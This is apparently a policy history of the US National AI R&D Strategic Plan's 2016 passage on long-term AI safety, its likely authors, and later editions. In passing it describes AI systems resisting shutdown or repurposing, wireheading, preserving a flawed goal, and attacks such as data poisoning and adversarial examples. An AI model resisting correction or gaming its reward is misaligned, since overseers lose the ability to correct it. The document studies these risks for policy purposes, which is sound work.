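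But the program could try to keep its goal and fail. To run faster, it might replace the code that counts trees with simpler code that also counts shrubs. The instruction to plant as many trees as possible would be unchanged, but the program would cover the countryside in shrubs. Small risks like this add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had a one in 1,000 chance of damaging the goal, the chance of the goal surviving 1,000 rewrites would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

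Some systems may have the wrong goal to begin with. Russell and colleagues expected very capable programs that learn from rewards to try wireheading, which Horvitz had discussed in Pittsburgh. Such a program could rewrite itself many times and perfectly preserve the wrong goal.

In the approach Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed, before changing itself, a system would have to prove that the change preserves its goals and that the new version will keep demanding such proofs. They described GOLEM, a design by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that makes only the changes it predicts will serve its original goal. Goertzel argued that it would either keep that goal or stop acting.

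Russell and colleagues pointed out a logical obstacle. Suppose program A is about to replace itself with program B, and B will act only on what it can prove to be safe. Before A can approve B, it has to establish that whatever B proves is true. If B reasons from the same axioms as A, A has to prove that its own axioms never lead to a false conclusion. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove even its own consistency. A could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. Russell and colleagues, citing work from MIRI among others, wrote that it was not yet clear whether this obstacle could be overcome.

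Even a valid proof may not guarantee that a system is safe. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that attackers had broken many communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs' assumptions didn't match how people had built the systems. Proving that a change preserves respect for human values would be much harder, and might be impossible. They thought researchers should try anyway, because they saw no other way to be highly confident that a system was safe.

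If a system's original goals were bad and nobody can change them, it will go on pursuing them. Russell and colleagues therefore also wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which don't resist when people switch them off or repurpose them. The task force's wording allows this, since a system could refuse to change its own values but let its owners change them. Still, corrigibility is a serious omission from a list of safeguards for machines that rewrite themselves. The closest Strategy 4 comes to mentioning it is a remark, in the pages on trust, that users should be able to recover control.

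Nobody has a proof of this kind for today's large AI models. Developers train these models by adjusting billions of numbers, and any goals a model has are somewhere in those numbers rather than in a line of code that could be put into a theorem. Researchers mostly rely on experiments instead, retraining a model and testing whether its behaviour has changed in ways they didn't intend.

### Where the list came from

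The long-term safety passage has no footnote of its own. The best clue is footnote 93, two pages earlier, where the task force gave examples of work on AI safety in general. The footnote names four works: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, the research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, the article by Dietterich and Horvitz, and the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy. (The drafters were in a hurry, or at least the footnote looks that way. Kaj Sotala appears in it as "K. S." and Yampolskiy has lost a letter.)

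| The plan's request | Amodei and colleagues | Russell and colleagues | Dietterich and Horvitz | Sotala and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Scalable oversight is the nearest of their five problems | Detecting anomalies | Almost the same words | AI systems that watch other AI systems |
| Confinement | Not among the five | "Containers" for AI systems | Not discussed | A section under that name |
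| Value learning | Not among the five | Inferring preferences from behaviour | Working out what people intend | A section under that name |
| Goals that survive self-modification | Not among the five | Verifying systems that modify themselves | Not discussed | Proving that changes preserve goals |

The request for self-monitoring almost certainly came from Dietterich and Horvitz. They described "self-monitoring architectures" in which a process continually monitors a system, checks that its behaviour fits "the core intentions of the designer", and intervenes or raises an alarm if it finds a problem. The task force wrote of "the original goals of human designers", where "original" makes sense for a system that may since have changed its goals.

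The task force took the idea of self-monitoring from Dietterich and Horvitz and applied it to software that improves itself. Dietterich and Horvitz had raised it in a discussion of software bugs, as a way to help cars and household robots cope with surprising inputs, and pointed to existing work on monitoring robots as they run. They doubted that an intelligence explosion could happen at all, because it seemed to conflict with what computer scientists know about how much computation learning and reasoning require.

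The two sceptics might not have objected. They wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating how people could lose control of machine intelligence, even if they judge the risks "to be very small and far in the future". They thought near-term problems were more important but also wanted scholarly work on superintelligence, which is close to the combined position of the two White House documents.

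The other three requests most resemble the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, which covers all of them and uses the terms "confinement" and "value learning". Sotala worked at MIRI, so the institute's ideas may have reached the plan through a footnote that omits most of his name. Russell and colleagues covered the same topics in slightly different words in the agenda that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

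Richard Mallah, who had asked in Pittsburgh for ways to verify systems that modify themselves, was one of two people whom Russell and colleagues thanked for major input into the agenda's first version. If the task force took its interest in self-modification from the agenda, Mallah may deserve some of the credit. The agenda divides its computer science research into verification, validity, security and control. Matheny, the task force's co-chair, who also spoke in Pittsburgh, had named almost the same four needs in the same order. A coincidence would be surprising, but it is possible because the terms are common in engineering.

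None of this proves who borrowed what. The task force also read the public comments OSTP had collected, including one in which Bostrom listed value learning among four topics. MIRI quotes him as asking how a system could "infer the preferences of human users". The task force wanted systems that infer the values, goals or intentions of users, wording at least as close to Bostrom's as to the survey's.

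Value learning is the only topic the two lists share. Bostrom's scalable oversight applies during training, while a self-monitoring system checks a program that is already running. Interruptibility would remove a program's incentive to resist, while confinement is for programs that might resist anyway. Reward hacking comes from a badly chosen objective, and a proof that the objective will survive many rewrites of the program would only guarantee that the flawed objective persists.

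The government task force's list is also more speculative than Bostrom's. He had offered "shovel ready" problems, while the task force asked for safeguards against software that didn't exist, and one of those safeguards may be mathematically impossible.

The task force gave no reason for spending money on something so uncertain, but Russell and colleagues had given one. They compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably never burn down. They argued that the research was worthwhile if the chance of very capable AI was more than negligible, and that few people could confidently call it negligible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. An official could accept the insurance argument and still believe the policy report's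 forecast. The argument justifies modest spending on safety research but doesn't help anyone decide the amount.

### General AI in Strategy 1

In Strategy 1, NITRD's task force also proposed research towards general AI. It thought that lessons from narrow AI might help with general AI, and vice versa. If the agencies had followed the plan in full, the government would have funded both general AI research and safeguards against general AI.

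Funding research on both general AI and its safety is not inconsistent, and funding only general AI would have been much worse. But the task force did not connect the two. It didn't propose that work on general AI should wait for progress on safety, or that safety should get a fixed share of the money, which Mallah had recommended to OSTP. Sotala and Yampolskiy had reported arguments on both sides of which should come first. One argument for starting with safety is that developing general AI is dangerous while nobody knows how to make it safe. An argument for starting on general AI early is that progress may be slow and gradual while tools and hardware are still primitive.

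The research plan was a little more careful than the policy report about when general AI might arrive. It said that most AI researchers thought general AI was decades away, but that there was "no general consensus", whereas the policy report claimed a consensus.

Strategy 1 also contains a better argument for starting safety research early than anything in the long-term safety passage. To show how slowly research can produce results, the task force pointed out that the foundations of the World Wide Web and of deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, date from the 1960s and took more than 30 years to become useful technologies. If research on controlling self-modifying software is as slow, work that began in 2016 would not be ready until after 2046, leaving little time to spare before the arrival of a technology that was supposedly decades away.

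### From two sentences to a programme

The passage sets no budget or deadline, names no agency to do the work, and includes no way to tell whether the work has succeeded. Much of the plan is like this because it left the agencies to choose their own priorities. But the task force could point to NASA's program in the pages on verification, and in those on security to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a DARPA contest in which AI programs autonomously analysed and countered cyberattacks. It mentioned no federal work on long-term safety.

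The task force proposed no benchmarks for long-term safety, though it could easily have suggested a measure of success for some of the requests. Engineers can plant faults in a program and count how many the monitor catches, or compare a value learner's predictions with what its user chooses next. In Strategy 6, the task force praised benchmarks as a way to measure success. One of its examples was a series of text-search tests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology began in 1992. More than 250 groups had taken part, and the task force wrote that the shared data had helped to revive research in the field.

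The plan ends with two recommendations. The first was for federal agencies to work together, through NITRD, on a framework for carrying out Strategies 1 to 6. The task force said that this might require new funding programmes, and that NITRD should consider forming a permanent interagency group on AI. The second was for NITRD to study the country's supply of AI researchers and its future needs. Neither recommendation mentions safety. To fund the four safeguards through this process, the agencies would have had to write the framework, include the safeguards in it, which the plan covers in two sentences on page 30, and pay for them from budgets that also had to cover better robots, faster chips and tools for diagnosing cancer.

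## Who wrote the two documents, and why they differ

The National Science and Technology Council did not record who wrote the long-term safety passage or the policy report's sentence about superintelligence having little impact on policy. It did list the members of the two drafting bodies, and enough is on record about the people who led them to make some informed guesses.

| | Policy report | Research plan |
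|---|---|---|
| Drafting body | NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence | NITRD Task Force on Artificial Intelligence |
| Co-chairs | Ed Felten (OSTP) and Michael Garris (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | Lynne Parker (National Science Foundation) and Jason Matheny (IARPA) |
| Other people named | Terah Lyons (OSTP), executive secretary | Ten members, a technical coordinator and 17 further contributors |
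| Cover letter | John Holdren and Megan Smith | Bryan Biegel and James Kurose |

Eight of the task force's ten ordinary members came from agencies that fund research or use a lot of it, such as NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency. DARPA sent John Launchbury, who had told the Pittsburgh audience to go "fast and secure". The other two were Garris and Gregory Shannon of OSTP. In the research plan, the National Science and Technology Council also thanked 17 people who helped write, edit and review it, five of them from the National Science Foundation. In all, 30 named people could have suggested the passage. In the policy report, the Council thanked "everyone who contributed" without naming them.

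The two bodies had different co-chairs, but they overlapped. Garris sat on both, and Shannon represented OSTP on the task force. The subcommittee included the National Science Foundation, where Parker worked, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to which IARPA belongs. Garris listed 16 agencies that gave input on the research plan or approved it. Many people therefore had a chance to remove the lines about self-modifying software. The lines stayed in, so those people either accepted them or didn't notice them.

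### Felten's doubts

Felten, a computer security specialist who had fought voting machine companies over the safety of their products, joined the White House in 2015. In Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), an interview from three months after the administration ended, he called himself the "quarterback" of the AI initiative and said he had probably spent more time on AI than on anything else.

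He gave three reasons for the reports. Companies such as Google and IBM were calling AI the most important thing they were working on, researchers were describing rapid progress in the laboratory, and people including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had raised the idea that humanity might lose control of a superhuman machine. He said that last idea was "in the air" and the government felt it should look into it. So fear of superintelligence helped to start an initiative that Felten had announced in May 2016 without mentioning superintelligence, an omission he didn't explain.

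Felten thought neither a robot apocalypse nor mass unemployment was likely, according to an attendee's notes from the Pittsburgh workshop. The attendee also credited him with the idea for the workshop, so although he doubted the most alarming reason for holding it, he apparently proposed the government's only public event on the technical safety of AI.

Felten set out his doubts at length in January 2018, beginning with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The singularity is a supposed moment when machine intelligence grows so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Felten called himself a "Singularity skeptic" and compared the idea with compound interest. Money that earns 1 per cent a year grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years. In a literal singularity, the doubling time would keep shrinking until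 it reached zero. Felten said virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially.

A commenter signing as Paul Christiano, the name of one of Amodei's co-authors on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, replied that humanity's growth had accelerated. The world's population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent, so the time it took to double fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. The commenter agreed that growth can't speed up for ever, but thought the interesting question was how much faster it could get before it reached a limit. They argued that an economy that doubled every year would feel like a singularity to most people, even if it wasn't one in the mathematical sense.

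Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also published Felten's second post, on why self-improvement might not be enough to produce an explosion. He argued that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades without making people ten billion times happier, because they still had to find ways to turn it into things they cared about. His other example, in a passage that Boing Boing reprinted in *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018), was that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although the computers and the programs' methods had both improved exponentially.

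The chess example is less reassuring than it looks, because a straight line on the rating scale means exponential growth in the odds of winning. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time, which is odds of nearly 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount, so a lead of 1,000 points means odds of more than 300 to 1. Felten had good evidence that progress in chess was steady, but that steady progress still took the programs past every human player, including the world champion.

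Felten's posts resemble the policy report's footnote doubting an intelligence explosion, and he may well have written the footnote. But his posts came 15 months after the report, and Dietterich and Horvitz had expressed much the same doubt in 2015, so someone else on the subcommittee could have taken the idea from them.

Felten seems to have believed what the subcommittee wrote, though Hibbard had suspected OSTP of playing AI down to keep the public calm. In April 2017, when Felten no longer had to speak for the White House, he still ranked AI with the internet and mobile computing. He also told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that people should look for AI's opportunities instead of treating it as "this scary thing that's happening to us".

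### Matheny and human extinction

By 2016, Jason Matheny had been writing about human extinction for nearly a decade. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), he argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if the danger was very unlikely, because everyone who might live in the future depends on it. He used asteroids as his example and estimated the cost of preventing an impact large enough to kill everyone.

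Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a research programme reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 7 billion people alive, that saves 7,000 lives on average. If extinction would also prevent the births of a thousand times as many people, the average benefit is about 7 million lives, and a government would readily pay for a vaccine that saved that many. The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate the risk.

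Reasoning this way, Matheny could have accepted the policy report's forecast that General AI was decades away, agreed that the fears were speculative, and still thought the government should pay for some research on them.

In 2008 Matheny returned to the subject in *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?*, written with Ćirković and Sandberg. The paper began with the worry that a new particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. From 2009 to 2010 he was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group. According to the biography posted with his talk *Government-driven science and technology* (2016), his work there focused on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects.

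He stayed in touch after joining the government. He became IARPA's director in 2015, and the Future of Humanity Institute later reported a visit at which he discussed biosecurity, AI safety and existential risk policy with its researchers. It also said it had been advising IARPA on existential risk "for some time". Bostrom told OSTP about this advice in his public comment. One of the task force's co-chairs already knew Bostrom and his arguments when the task force read the comments.

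Matheny also spoke at a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them worried about AI. His talk, *Government Driven Science & Technology* (2016), was on 7 August according to the conference programme, about halfway through the task force's drafting. He was evidently comfortable among people who took superintelligence seriously, and didn't hide it.

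None of this shows that he wrote the passage. He ran an agency and may have left the drafting to others, as directors usually do.

### The other names

Lynne Parker was a roboticist from the University of Tennessee, known for research on teams of robots that divide work among themselves. In 2016 she headed the National Science Foundation division that covers AI. A roboticist would have ordinary reasons to want machines that check their own behaviour, since robots fail in ways their designers didn't foresee. But there is no more evidence for her authorship than for Matheny's.

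Garris worked on neural networks at the end of the 1980s, when researchers were training them to read postcodes on envelopes, just before funding for the field dried up. In 2017 he summarised both documents in a set of slides. Under Strategy 4, he listed four of the plan's five areas of safety research and left out long-term safety. On the same slide, he included "general, scalable, human-like AI" under Strategy 1.

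Garris, the only person named as a member of both bodies, evidently didn't consider the passage one of the plan's main points. Its absence from his slide doesn't prove he disliked it, since a slide has to leave things out.

John Holdren and Megan Smith, Felten's superiors, signed the policy report's cover letter, which contains a 20-year forecast for machine intelligence. That forecast is the report's only signed statement about General AI. The National Security Council had a seat on the subcommittee but not on the task force, and the published list doesn't name the person who held it. Tom Kalil, OSTP's deputy director for technology and innovation, is not listed as a member of either group.

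### What Obama told *Wired*

On 12 October 2016, the day the two documents came out, *Wired* published online a conversation about AI between President Obama and Joi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. Obama was guest editor of the magazine's November issue. According to MIT News' *President Obama discusses artificial intelligence*, the two met at the White House, and *Wired*'s editor, Scott Dadich, asked the questions.

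In a passage quoted by MIRI, Obama said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away". According to Futurism's *Obama*, he had told his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile governments and other attackers breaking into computer systems. He said this would be much like existing cybersecurity work, but against better attackers. He also said most people were worried about losing their jobs to machines, not about the singularity.

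He allowed that he might be wrong. He said he had talked to Musk and others who were worried, and he called watching for benchmarks a precaution, though he added that general AI might never come.

The subcommittee reached nearly the same position as Obama. It too expected General AI to take decades, put present dangers first and wanted the government to watch for milestones. It went further by also wanting research on longer-term capabilities, and by claiming that the right policies hardly depended on whether the fears were justified. Obama's position is easier to defend because he only set priorities for his staff. A president can tell his security team to deal with hackers first without claiming that he would say the same if he knew a superintelligence was coming.

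The drafters may have followed the president's view, but Obama may just as easily have been repeating what Felten's office had told him. Futurism dates the interview to August, when both documents were still in draft. Felten told Princeton that he had briefed officials in the White House and across the government, and Ito named him as one of the president's "amazing team" on technology. Either way, by the end of the summer the subcommittee would have had to contradict the president to say that superintelligence should shape current policy, while the task force could ask for research on it without contradicting anyone.

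### Why the documents differ

The two documents conflict less than the quotations suggest, and nothing on page 30 of the research plan contradicts the policy report. The policy report recommended research on longer-term capabilities and on managing them, and the research plan covers both. In Strategy 1 the task force proposed research towards general AI, and in Strategy 4 it proposed ways to keep self-modifying software under control.

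The remaining difference is mostly in how the two documents treat long-term AI safety. The subcommittee described a frightening future, called it speculative and discussed it no further. The task force left that future out and listed four things for engineers to build.

The documents surely differ partly because different people wrote them. Their small inconsistencies, over the number of public workshops and whether experts had reached a consensus on General AI, are good evidence of this. Nobody stood to gain from these discrepancies, and an editor who compared the drafts closely would have caught them. The two groups probably worked largely apart, despite Garris, so their documents would have differed somewhat regardless of anyone's intentions.

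Felten's scepticism and Matheny's worry only partly explain the difference between the policy report and the research plan. The policy report's drafters also read work by people worried about long-term AI risk. They cited a survey by Müller and Bostrom and a MIRI paper on failed predictions about AI, which MIRI was pleased to see. The research plan took the idea of self-monitoring almost word for word from Dietterich and Horvitz, who were sceptics. Anyone who had read the four works in the plan's footnote on safety could have compiled the list, even someone who thought superintelligence was nonsense but found the engineering interesting.

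The two documents also differ partly because they had different purposes. Felten said that one aim of the reports was to focus on issues important to public policy. The research plan was meant to cover work that industry would neglect, and companies had little to gain in 2016 from working out how to confine a machine that didn't exist. A government can fund research on a distant risk without changing its current policy, so OSTP had no need to object to the passage.

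This explanation is less convincing as an account of what the drafters intended. The subcommittee recommended research on longer-term capabilities without referring readers to the part of the plan that described such research, and the task force didn't mention the recommendation in its passage on long-term safety. If the two groups had agreed to split the subject, they would probably have added a cross-reference.

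A more cynical explanation is that officials included the passage as a concession to experts who were worried about superintelligence. Some evidence supports this. Felten acknowledged that the worries had helped to prompt the initiative, so officials knew there were people to satisfy. The passage was also easy to overlook, and the document committed nobody to spending money.

But nearly everything in the research plan was equally easy to include. The task force also asked for software that could understand children's speech, which nobody suspects was a concession. A concession also has to reach the people it is meant for, and they could easily have missed one on page 30. When MIRI welcomed the policy report, it singled out the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. If officials were trying to please worried experts, they had already done it in that report, which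 was the more prominent document. Felten described no such bargain in his interview, and the documents contain no sign of one.

The evidence fits separate drafting, with a reasonable division of subjects, better than it fits a deal. Matheny is the person most likely to have wanted the passage, because he is the only leading figure known to have worked on human extinction, but this is an inference from his biography. The public record shows that he co-chaired the task force, that he knew Bostrom's institute well and that the task force cited research on controlling general AI. It does not show that he proposed the four safeguards, or even that anyone had to argue for them. Felten's interview is the closest thing to an explanation from one of the leading drafters. In it, he explains why the government studied superintelligence but not how the subcommittee arrived at its wording.

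### Where they went next

Felten returned to Princeton to direct its Center for Information Technology Policy. Lyons became the first executive director of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by several large technology companies. Garris was still co-chairing the subcommittee in 2017, now with Daniel Oates, a foreign affairs officer at the State Department.

Parker moved to OSTP as assistant director for artificial intelligence. Federal News Network reported that she worked there on updating the plan she had helped to write. The White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021) lists her as director of the National AI Initiative, a post she held under President Biden.

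Congress appointed Matheny to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. He later left IARPA and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. According to the U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he then worked at the White House, where he was in charge of technology and national security policy for both OSTP and the National Security Council, before taking over the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, in July 2022.

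## The 2019 edition of the research plan

When Donald Trump took office in January 2017, most of the people who had run Obama's AI initiative left, but the subcommittee that drafted the policy report continued. Garris still co-chaired it, and its charter was due to end on 31 July 2017, according to slides he showed the HPC User Forum, a group of supercomputer users. It is unclear what the subcommittee did after that. In June 2018 NITRD called it "recently reconstituted", so it had probably lapsed, or at least stopped working, for part of the time in between.

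In May 2018, the new administration's OSTP brought more than 100 officials, researchers and executives to a summit on AI for American industry. In its summary of the summit, the White House (2018) said it had made funding for fundamental AI research a priority. It also created a Select Committee on AI, made up of the heads of the main research agencies, and placed it above the old subcommittee. The NSTC chartered the committee to coordinate federal research and keep the United States in the lead.

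On 27 June 2018 the Select Committee and OSTP approved a permanent NITRD working group on AI research. In the 2016 research plan, the task force had suggested that NITRD consider forming one.

### The milestones for General AI

In recommendations 10 to 12, the policy report had recommended that the government watch for signs at home, abroad and inside companies that General AI was coming, with the subcommittee doing much of the monitoring. This had been part of the subcommittee's job from the start, according to Conn (2016), who wrote in June 2016 that it would follow "advances and milestones of AI development".

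No public report on the milestones appears to exist. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* covers the progress agencies made in their own research programmes, not how close anyone was to General AI. In 2019 the National Science and Technology Council listed the subcommittee's duties as carrying out the Select Committee's instructions, maintaining the research plan, and dealing with policy issues in areas such as testing, standards and education. The list did not include watching for General AI. The policy report's idea of a "community of practice" among the government's AI practitioners, from recommendation 4, lasted better. By 2019 the NITRD working group was serving as one for researchers, and it also reported how much the agencies spent on AI research.

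The government may still have been monitoring AI and briefing officials privately. Recommendation 10 asked for regular reports to senior officials and only suggested that the government consider informing the public. Intelligence agencies also had obvious reasons to follow AI in other countries.

Still, researchers were starting to make progress on transfer learning, which the researchers consulted by officials in 2016 had most often named as the problem to watch. In October 2018 Google researchers released BERT, a program that learned once from a large body of text and then needed only a little extra training to set records on eleven language tests. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had learned only to predict the next word on web pages but could also summarise articles, answer questions and translate a little. Neither was close to General AI, but an official tracking the 2016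 milestones would have had good reason to report both.

The Council came closest to this in a footnote to its 2019 edition, which cited an OpenAI analysis showing that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling roughly every three and a half months. The Council cited it to show that researchers would need more computers.

### The 2018 consultation

In August 2018, the administration told the Select Committee to revise the research plan. NITRD's *Request for Information* (2018), issued on 26 September, gave the public a month to comment on whether the plan needed revising and which aims the government should add, remove or change.

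NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018) lists 46 responses, down from 161 in 2016. Bostrom's institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which had all written to OSTP in 2016, are not on the list. Neither is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The people who had argued hardest for research on long-term safety thus made no recorded attempt to defend or improve the plan's passage in favor of it. Lack of time is a poor explanation, since the 2016 consultation was slightly shorter.

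OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was by then working, is the closest thing to a long-term safety group on the list. In 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), to which Congress had appointed Matheny, released a summary of 42 of the responses, *Trends in Responses to the RFI*. According to the summary, OpenAI asked the government to prioritize AI safety research. It also wanted more measurement of AI with "dual use" in mind, meaning technology that can do harm as well as good.

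The fullest comment on Strategy 4 came from AAAI, the scientific society. AAAI (2018) repeated much of what the society had told OSTP two years earlier, including its call for a funded discipline of AI safety engineering and its statement that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Despite that scepticism, it suggested using AI to watch other AI systems for dangerous behaviour and "safely shut them down". This is close to self-monitoring, one of the four long-term safeguards that the 2016 task force had requested.

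Other respondents who mentioned safety were mostly thinking of present systems. According to NSCAI, General Electric said AI must be as safe as the alternatives without AI, and ISACA, an association of computer auditors, wanted a way to test how well systems resist attack. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, asked for research on how to prove, with a body of evidence, that a system is dependable.

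EPIC, a privacy group, made the most far-reaching proposal, an obligation to terminate any AI system that people can no longer control. But the owners of such a system may also be unable to switch it off, so the rule would work only if somebody had first solved Bostrom's problem of interruptibility. The 2016 task force had left interruptibility off its list of safeguards. The drafters did not add it, although EPIC's comment gave them a good opportunity to do so.

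MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, was more interested in whether anybody would carry out the plan. It wanted the Council to set specific outcomes instead of ideals for agencies to consider, name a lead agency for each outcome, and check agencies' budget requests against those outcomes. Long-term safety would have benefited more than most subjects, because no agency was responsible for it. The software industry's trade association, by contrast, said the plan should not dictate agencies' research.

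The AI Select Committee (2018) discussed how to track the plan's progress when it met that autumn. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, wrote in the new edition's cover letter that the plan still set no research agendas for individual agencies and instead provided "an expectation for the overall portfolio." This wording is slightly firmer than that of 2016, but it made no agency responsible for long-term safety.

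Kratsios also wrote that nobody had called for removing any of the seven strategies. This is weak support for the long-term safety passage, because Strategy 4 covers topics from medical diagnosis to hacking, and a respondent could want to keep it without having noticed two sentences about software that rewrites itself.

### Strategy 4, line by line

On 11 February 2019, before the new edition came out, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. It directed the heads of research agencies to treat AI as a priority when they planned their budgets, as far as it suited their missions. The 2016 plan had come with no such instruction. But the priority was AI as a whole, so an agency could comply without spending anything on safety. The order also called for technical standards to support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems.

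The Council published the new edition in June. It reprinted the 2016 text of each strategy with minor edits, put new material above it in a shaded box, and warned readers that some of the older details might be out of date. It also added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with companies and universities.

| Part of Strategy 4 | What changed in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Opening, and the four reasons why safety is hard | Nothing |
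| Footnote on AI safety research | The same four works, with the names of Sotala and Yampolskiy corrected |
| Explainability | Nothing |
| Trust | Nothing |
| Verification and validation | The text is the same, but the example of NASA's monitoring program is gone |
| Security against attacks | Small corrections and updated references |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | Nothing |
| Shaded box, "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems" | New, at about 600 words, with a list of recent government work |

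The Trump administration's 2019 edition repeated, word for word, the Obama administration's request for research on recursive self-improvement, confinement, value learning and goals that survive self-modification. The editors' approach was to keep the old text, and they changed very little of it. They restored Sotala's name in the safety footnote and corrected the spelling of Yampolskiy's, which is still missing a letter in a footnote to Strategy 3. These corrections suggest careful proofreading of the safety footnote, but they don't show that anyone reconsidered the passage and endorsed it.

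The new box is better evidence of what officials cared about in 2019, and most of it is about attackers. The Council wrote that people could now make AI systems behave wrongly, learn something false or "reveal the wrong thing". For example, an office door might open when a camera recognises an employee. A thief could wear glasses with a pattern that makes the program misidentify him as the manager (an adversarial example). He could add his own photograph to the training data under the manager's name (data poisoning). Or he could query the program repeatedly until he can reconstruct an employee's face from its outputs (model inversion). The Council admitted that technical solutions to these problems "remain elusive".

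It wanted algorithms with "provable robustness guarantees" against whole classes of attackers. For a program *f* that labels photographs, the usual guarantee is that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* no larger than *ε*

where *x* is the original photograph and *ε* is a limit on how much the attacker can alter it. If the proof holds, no alteration within the limit will change the label. An attacker who exceeds the limit, for instance by holding up a different photograph, is outside the guarantee. This is a much smaller ambition than the old request for proof that a system's values will survive its own changes to itself. It is also more practical, and by 2019 researchers could already prove such guarantees for some programs.

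Beside the box, the Council listed recent government work on Strategy 4: guidance for self-driving vehicles, a Defense Department commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety", and three research programmes on defending AI from attack, none of which was about self-modifying software.

The emphasis had therefore moved towards robustness, security and trust, although all three were already in the 2016 text. The exception is the box's final paragraph, in which the Council asked for methods to make "the creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" safe, and said these methods must scale with the capability of AI. It also asked for benchmarks for testing the safety of "increasingly powerful systems". This request was an improvement, because the 2016 task force had proposed no way to measure progress on long-term safety. The paragraph fits the worry about very capable machines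 better than anything else in the new material, though it doesn't mention self-improvement or refer to the older passage two pages later.

The Council wanted safety measures to rest on "human evaluators' understanding", which is sensible for a system that people can follow. But if a system does something its evaluators don't understand, they may give it a good mark for the parts they do understand.

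### General AI becomes a federal goal

The section on general-purpose AI in Strategy 1 is also the same in both editions, apart from trivial edits. In 2019, as in 2016, the Council wrote that most researchers thought general AI was decades away but that there was no general consensus. The Council did not adjust the estimate or cite a newer survey in the 2019 edition.

In the new box for Strategy 1, the Council said the government must keep funding fundamental research "to strive toward the long-term goal of general-purpose AI", and that fully realising this vision would take sustained effort alongside the work on machine learning. The Council was now treating general AI as something the government should help to achieve, whereas in 2016 the task force had described it as a long-standing ambition of researchers and proposed research towards it.

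The same box includes a call for research to make AI systems robust, fair, explainable and secure, but it does not mention keeping a general AI under control. A reader of only the shaded boxes would have learned that the government wanted general AI and, sixteen pages later, would have found one paragraph on containing powerful systems. The reasons for connecting the two subjects were as good as they had been in 2016, but the 2019 edition still did not connect them.

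The Council also said that the 2019 edition was "solely concerned" with research priorities and did not recommend any policy or regulation. The edition therefore neither repeated nor withdrew the policy report's judgement that superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

### Parker and the 2020 act

The opening pages of the 2019 edition name no drafters, so it is harder to tell who wrote it than who wrote the first. The Select Committee assigned the writing to its subcommittee and the NITRD working group. AIwire's *NSF, Federal Partners Update National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) reports that the National Science Foundation, DARPA and OSTP co-chaired the Select Committee. Federal News Network reported that Parker worked on the update at OSTP, but that doesn't show which words she wrote or whether she had any part in keeping the long-term safety passage.

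No law had required either edition, but the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required a committee of federal agencies to produce a strategic plan for AI within two years and to update it at least every three years. The act was part of the annual defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021 over Trump's veto. The act also created the National AI Initiative Office, which Parker went on to direct. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute later commented on the plan in its *RFI Response* (2022), a letter addressed to that office among others, and supported the eight aims of the 2019 edition.

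The act gave future editions a legal basis, but it did little for long-term safety. Congress listed safety as a research subject, along with ethics, law, the environment, security and bias. The act did not mention superintelligence or self-improving software, so the drafters of the next edition could delete the long-term safety passage and still comply with the law.

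## The 2023 edition of the research plan and what followed it

The National AI Initiative Act gave the government until the start of 2023 to produce a strategic plan for AI. On 2 February 2022 the Biden administration's OSTP asked the public how to revise the 2019 edition. NITRD's *Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022) gave people 30 days to respond, until 4 March. NITRD also held two online sessions that month, announced in *Listening Sessions on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2022), where anyone who registered could speak for three minutes. NITRD particularly wanted to hear from groups "too often left out of the conversation".

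The government received just over 60 written responses, compared with 46 in 2018 and 161 in 2016. Most discussed the ethical and social effects of AI (Strategy 3) or its safety and security (Strategy 4).

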